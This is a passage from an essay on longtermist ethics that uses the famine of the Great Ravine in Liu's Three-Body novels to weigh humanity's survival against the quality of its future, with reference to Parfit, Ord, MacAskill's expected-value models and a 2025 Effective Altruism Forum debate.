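Mogensen groups Parfit with Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about threats to humanity's future. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord used to take comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never exist can't suffer. He changed his mind partly for utilitarian reasons and partly because of ideals beyond happiness.

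One can also think that survival is worthwhile only if what survives is good enough, as Jiang did when he refused to eat the last woman. The philosopher Handfield argues that impartial reasons to prolong the species are likely to reverse eventually and favour ending it. The last few generations might then face a tragic conflict between an impartial duty to let humanity end and the attachments and projects they still live for.

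The motto rules out only the extreme form of the first view, in which humanity's value outweighs whatever happens to its members. The governments before the Great Ravine acted as if they believed this. Frick claims only that humanity's value can be one reason among others to keep it going. The survivors' rule, which puts perpetuating civilization second, is compatible with that claim.

Parfit's view is harder to classify, because he would have agreed with the survivors that civilization exists for people, but added that nearly all of those people are still to come. They disagree over whether lives that may never happen can outweigh the life of a child who is starving now. The "good enough" view fits the motto best, though nobody at the lunch table suggests that a starving civilization should end, and their own comfortable lives in Year 205 depend on it having continued.

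Read literally, "rather than give civilization years" comes closest to a view outside these three, which Torres (2025) calls an equivalence view in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On this view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, including the fear, pain and early deaths. If people stopped having children and lived out their lives happily, their extinction would not be bad.

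Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a reason to doubt this. Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects that much of what they do, such as cancer research, would come to seem pointless, even though they would live just as long. If he is right, life is worse in a civilization with no future, so people who want to give civilization to the years must also care how many years remain. The recovery after the Great Ravine isn't much of a counterexample, since the fleet was still centuries away.

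### Quality times duration

The simplest way to put quality and duration on one scale is to multiply them:

value of a civilization = average quality per year × number of years

"Quality" has to cover everyone alive in a given year, so that a famine lowers it both by killing people and by making the rest miserable. Suppose a good civilization scores 10 a year and lasts a century, for a total of 1,000. A drab one that scores 2 a year would pass that total after 500 years. But if life is worse than nothing for the people living it, the score is negative and extra time does harm. At −2 a year, the total is −200 after a century and −2,000 after a millennium. Someone can think ordinary life is good and still accept this, since life in the Australian camps that the Trisolarans set up in *Death's End* would probably score below zero.

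So the model supports the motto when quality is below zero. Above zero it doesn't, because doubling the duration does exactly as much good as doubling the quality. Anyone who thinks quality still comes first in that case has to reject the model's assumption that value is quality multiplied by duration.

Parfit himself gave a reason to reject it, at least for a single life. In a 1986 essay, he imagined choosing between another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he called the Century of Ecstasy, and an endless life barely worth living, which he called the Drab Eternity. The only good things in the Drab Eternity are muzak and potatoes. He thought the century was the better future, however long the drab life lasted. Many people would agree, and might say the same about a civilization.

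That position is awkward to defend, though. Making the wonderful century 1 percent less good and twice as long looks like an improvement. After enough repetitions of that change, the result is something like the Drab Eternity, so anyone who prefers the century has to find a step where doubling the time wasn't worth a 1 percent loss. Moving from a person to a civilization also raises the same problem as the older saying, since the extra years would belong to other people.

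### When survival is likely and the future is mediocre

Governments can't choose how long civilization will last, but they can change the odds that it survives. A second model therefore multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose the chance is 80 percent, and the future would be worth 10 percent of the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8 percent of the value of the best possible future.

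Removing all risk of extinction would raise this from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, at the same odds of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. These two gains together still fall short of a perfect score by 0.18, which can be gained only by solving both problems. Survival also becomes ten times as valuable once the future is as good as it can be, because removing the same 20 percent risk of extinction would then add 0.20 instead of 0.02.

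These illustrative numbers come from William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the best-known longtermists. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says they are close to his own views and uses them to argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as making sure it survives. (By "survival" he means avoiding any near-total loss of value this century, so some catastrophes that leave people alive count as failures to survive.) Raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the risk to survival entirely. The result depends heavily on the inputs. With a 99 percent chance of survival and a future worth 1 percent of the best, the gap in quality is almost 10,000 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, also try a 65 percent chance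 of survival and a future worth half the best, which makes the gap in quality 1.9 times as large a problem.

The answer reverses when survival is the bigger worry. If humanity had a 10 percent chance against the Trisolarans and a future worth half the best possible, the expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from extinction and only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from poor quality. On these numbers, the early governments of the Trisolar Crisis were right to think about survival first, but wrong to think that starving their people would do much to secure it.

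A future worth 10 percent of the best need not be miserable, because MacAskill measures against what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. He thinks a world like ours without its worst flaws, and with plenty of everything people now want, might fall far short of that. To explain why, he and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays, treat the value of the future as several factors multiplied together. People could go wrong about any of them, such as what makes a life go well or how to treat digital minds. A society that got half marks on each of four such questions would end up with about 6 percent of the best possible value.

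Most of the missing 0.72 could therefore be lost opportunity, with very little suffering. Someone who has held a starving child might reasonably not care about lost opportunity the way they care about hunger. MacAskill's argument and the motto both favour quality, but the survivors were asking for enough to eat.

MacAskill and Trammell add that worlds that need saving tend to be in poor shape for other reasons too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a future worth 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a future worth 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The averages are 10 percent and 20 percent, as before. If somebody then prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that this was the badly run world, so the future they saved is worth only about 1.9 percent on average.

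### What people can change

A larger loss is not necessarily easier to reduce. Suppose one project removes 1 percent of the extinction risk in MacAskill's example, and another that costs the same removes 0.01 percent of the gap in quality. The first gains 0.0002 and the second 0.000072, so the first gains nearly three times as much even though it addresses a much smaller problem.

MacAskill regards this as the best argument against his position. Most people want to live, so they will strongly support preventing a disaster if someone can show that the danger is real. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, and from this he and Trammell calculate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of everyone in the country dying. There is no comparable demand for a better far future. A single country can also stockpile protective equipment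 against a pandemic, while many ways of improving the future need international agreement. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on than preventing disasters, but also more neglected by roughly the same factor, so the two considerations cancel out. The case for equal priority relies on these very rough guesses.

The main reply to MacAskill is that a civilization must survive to improve. A bad one may reform, as humanity did after the Great Ravine. People who are unsure what a good future would look like have an extra reason to keep humanity going, because later generations may know better.

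This works only as long as later generations are free to change course. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in MacAskill's series, describes how they might lose that freedom. Even very stable regimes ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, or a rival or a new technology upset their plans. Future rulers might live indefinitely, choose the values of the next generation, or have AI systems enforce a constitution forever. They wouldn't need all that power at the start, because a government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. This is speculative, but if it happened, the bad institutions would survive along with the people.

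In the same essay, MacAskill argues that human extinction might not be the end of civilization. He thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build one if humans alone died out, and gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos. In that case, preventing human extinction mostly decides who lives here, and it matters what they are like. This is easier to accept in Liu's universe, where alien civilizations are common.

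### The forum debate of 2025

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, spent a week on this question. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked users whether the next person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance that intelligent life from Earth goes extinct than by improving the futures in which it survives. Such life could include digital minds. A future under an immortal dictator counted as survival, so preventing it counted as improving the future.

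Users placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The forum's wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as a picture, but many voters explained their positions in comments. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Matt Boyd called survival a "necessary precondition" and the more tractable goal. A user called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett was wary of shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, because visions he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today.

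Others doubted that the future would be good. John Salter expected it to be bad on average, in which case a better chance of survival would mean more harm. Asked why he didn't try to cause extinction, he replied that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying or killing. Another user, Tax Geek, took a view close to the motto. He wrote that humans will die out at some point, and that from an impartial point of view he didn't much care whether it happened in 500 years or 600, because he saw no moral value in the lives that might have filled the extra century. David Mathers pointed out that several theories would give those lives some value, not only those that add up value as Parfit did.

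The most useful objection was to the choice itself. Dan Keys compared extinction to a serious car crash, which is bad because it might kill you and because surviving it might leave you much worse off. Losing a war can be like that for a nation, and losing to the Trisolarans certainly would be. A user called jackva complained that few projects predictably serve one goal rather than the other, so settling the question wouldn't change much. That is probably true of most practical work, but not of the Great Ravine, where the policy meant to prolong civilization ruined it. The forum returned to the subject in April 2026, when *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited users to put questions to Moorhouse.

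### Sacrificing people for the future

The survivors' question about the starving child is a problem for both models, because a long enough future makes almost any present suffering look small. Suppose a good civilization could last a million years with a steady population. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 10,000 good years. A fifty-year famine would cancel that gain only if each year of it were 200 times as bad as a good year is good. A planner using these numbers could approve the Great Ravine and believe it was the responsible choice.

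Critics have accused longtermists of more or less this. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) argues that longtermists turn humanity's potential into an ultimate aim that everybody has a duty to serve. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects to the sacrifices this could demand of people in the present. Much of the criticism concerns *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill. A critic for the research centre global dis:connect summarises the paper as claiming that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are best because of their effects on the far future, and that those benefits are far greater than anything achievable in the near term.

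Greaves and MacAskill's thesis is about which options have the best results, and they make a separate, more guarded claim about what people ought to do. People ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, doing so breaks no serious moral constraint, such as the one against killing, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Starving billions of people plainly doesn't meet those conditions, but Greaves and MacAskill think the decisions they have in mind, such as where a donor gives money, do. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill likewise says he isn't claiming that people should always maximise the good whatever the means or the self-sacrifice, and he accepts special obligations to those alive now.

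How reassuring this is depends partly on how far the view extends. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) points out that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks and choices. Many critics worry about a broader version, in which the far future determines the value of nearly everything people do, and would still do so after society had spent a great deal on it. The governments of the Trisolar Crisis were in a similar position, with one distant event determining every budget.

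The answer rules out the famine as a policy, but only because of its constraints. When the stakes are this large, officials will be tempted to decide that a given constraint isn't serious or that a harm is minor. The constitutional limits on war spending that followed the Great Ravine leave much less to their judgement.
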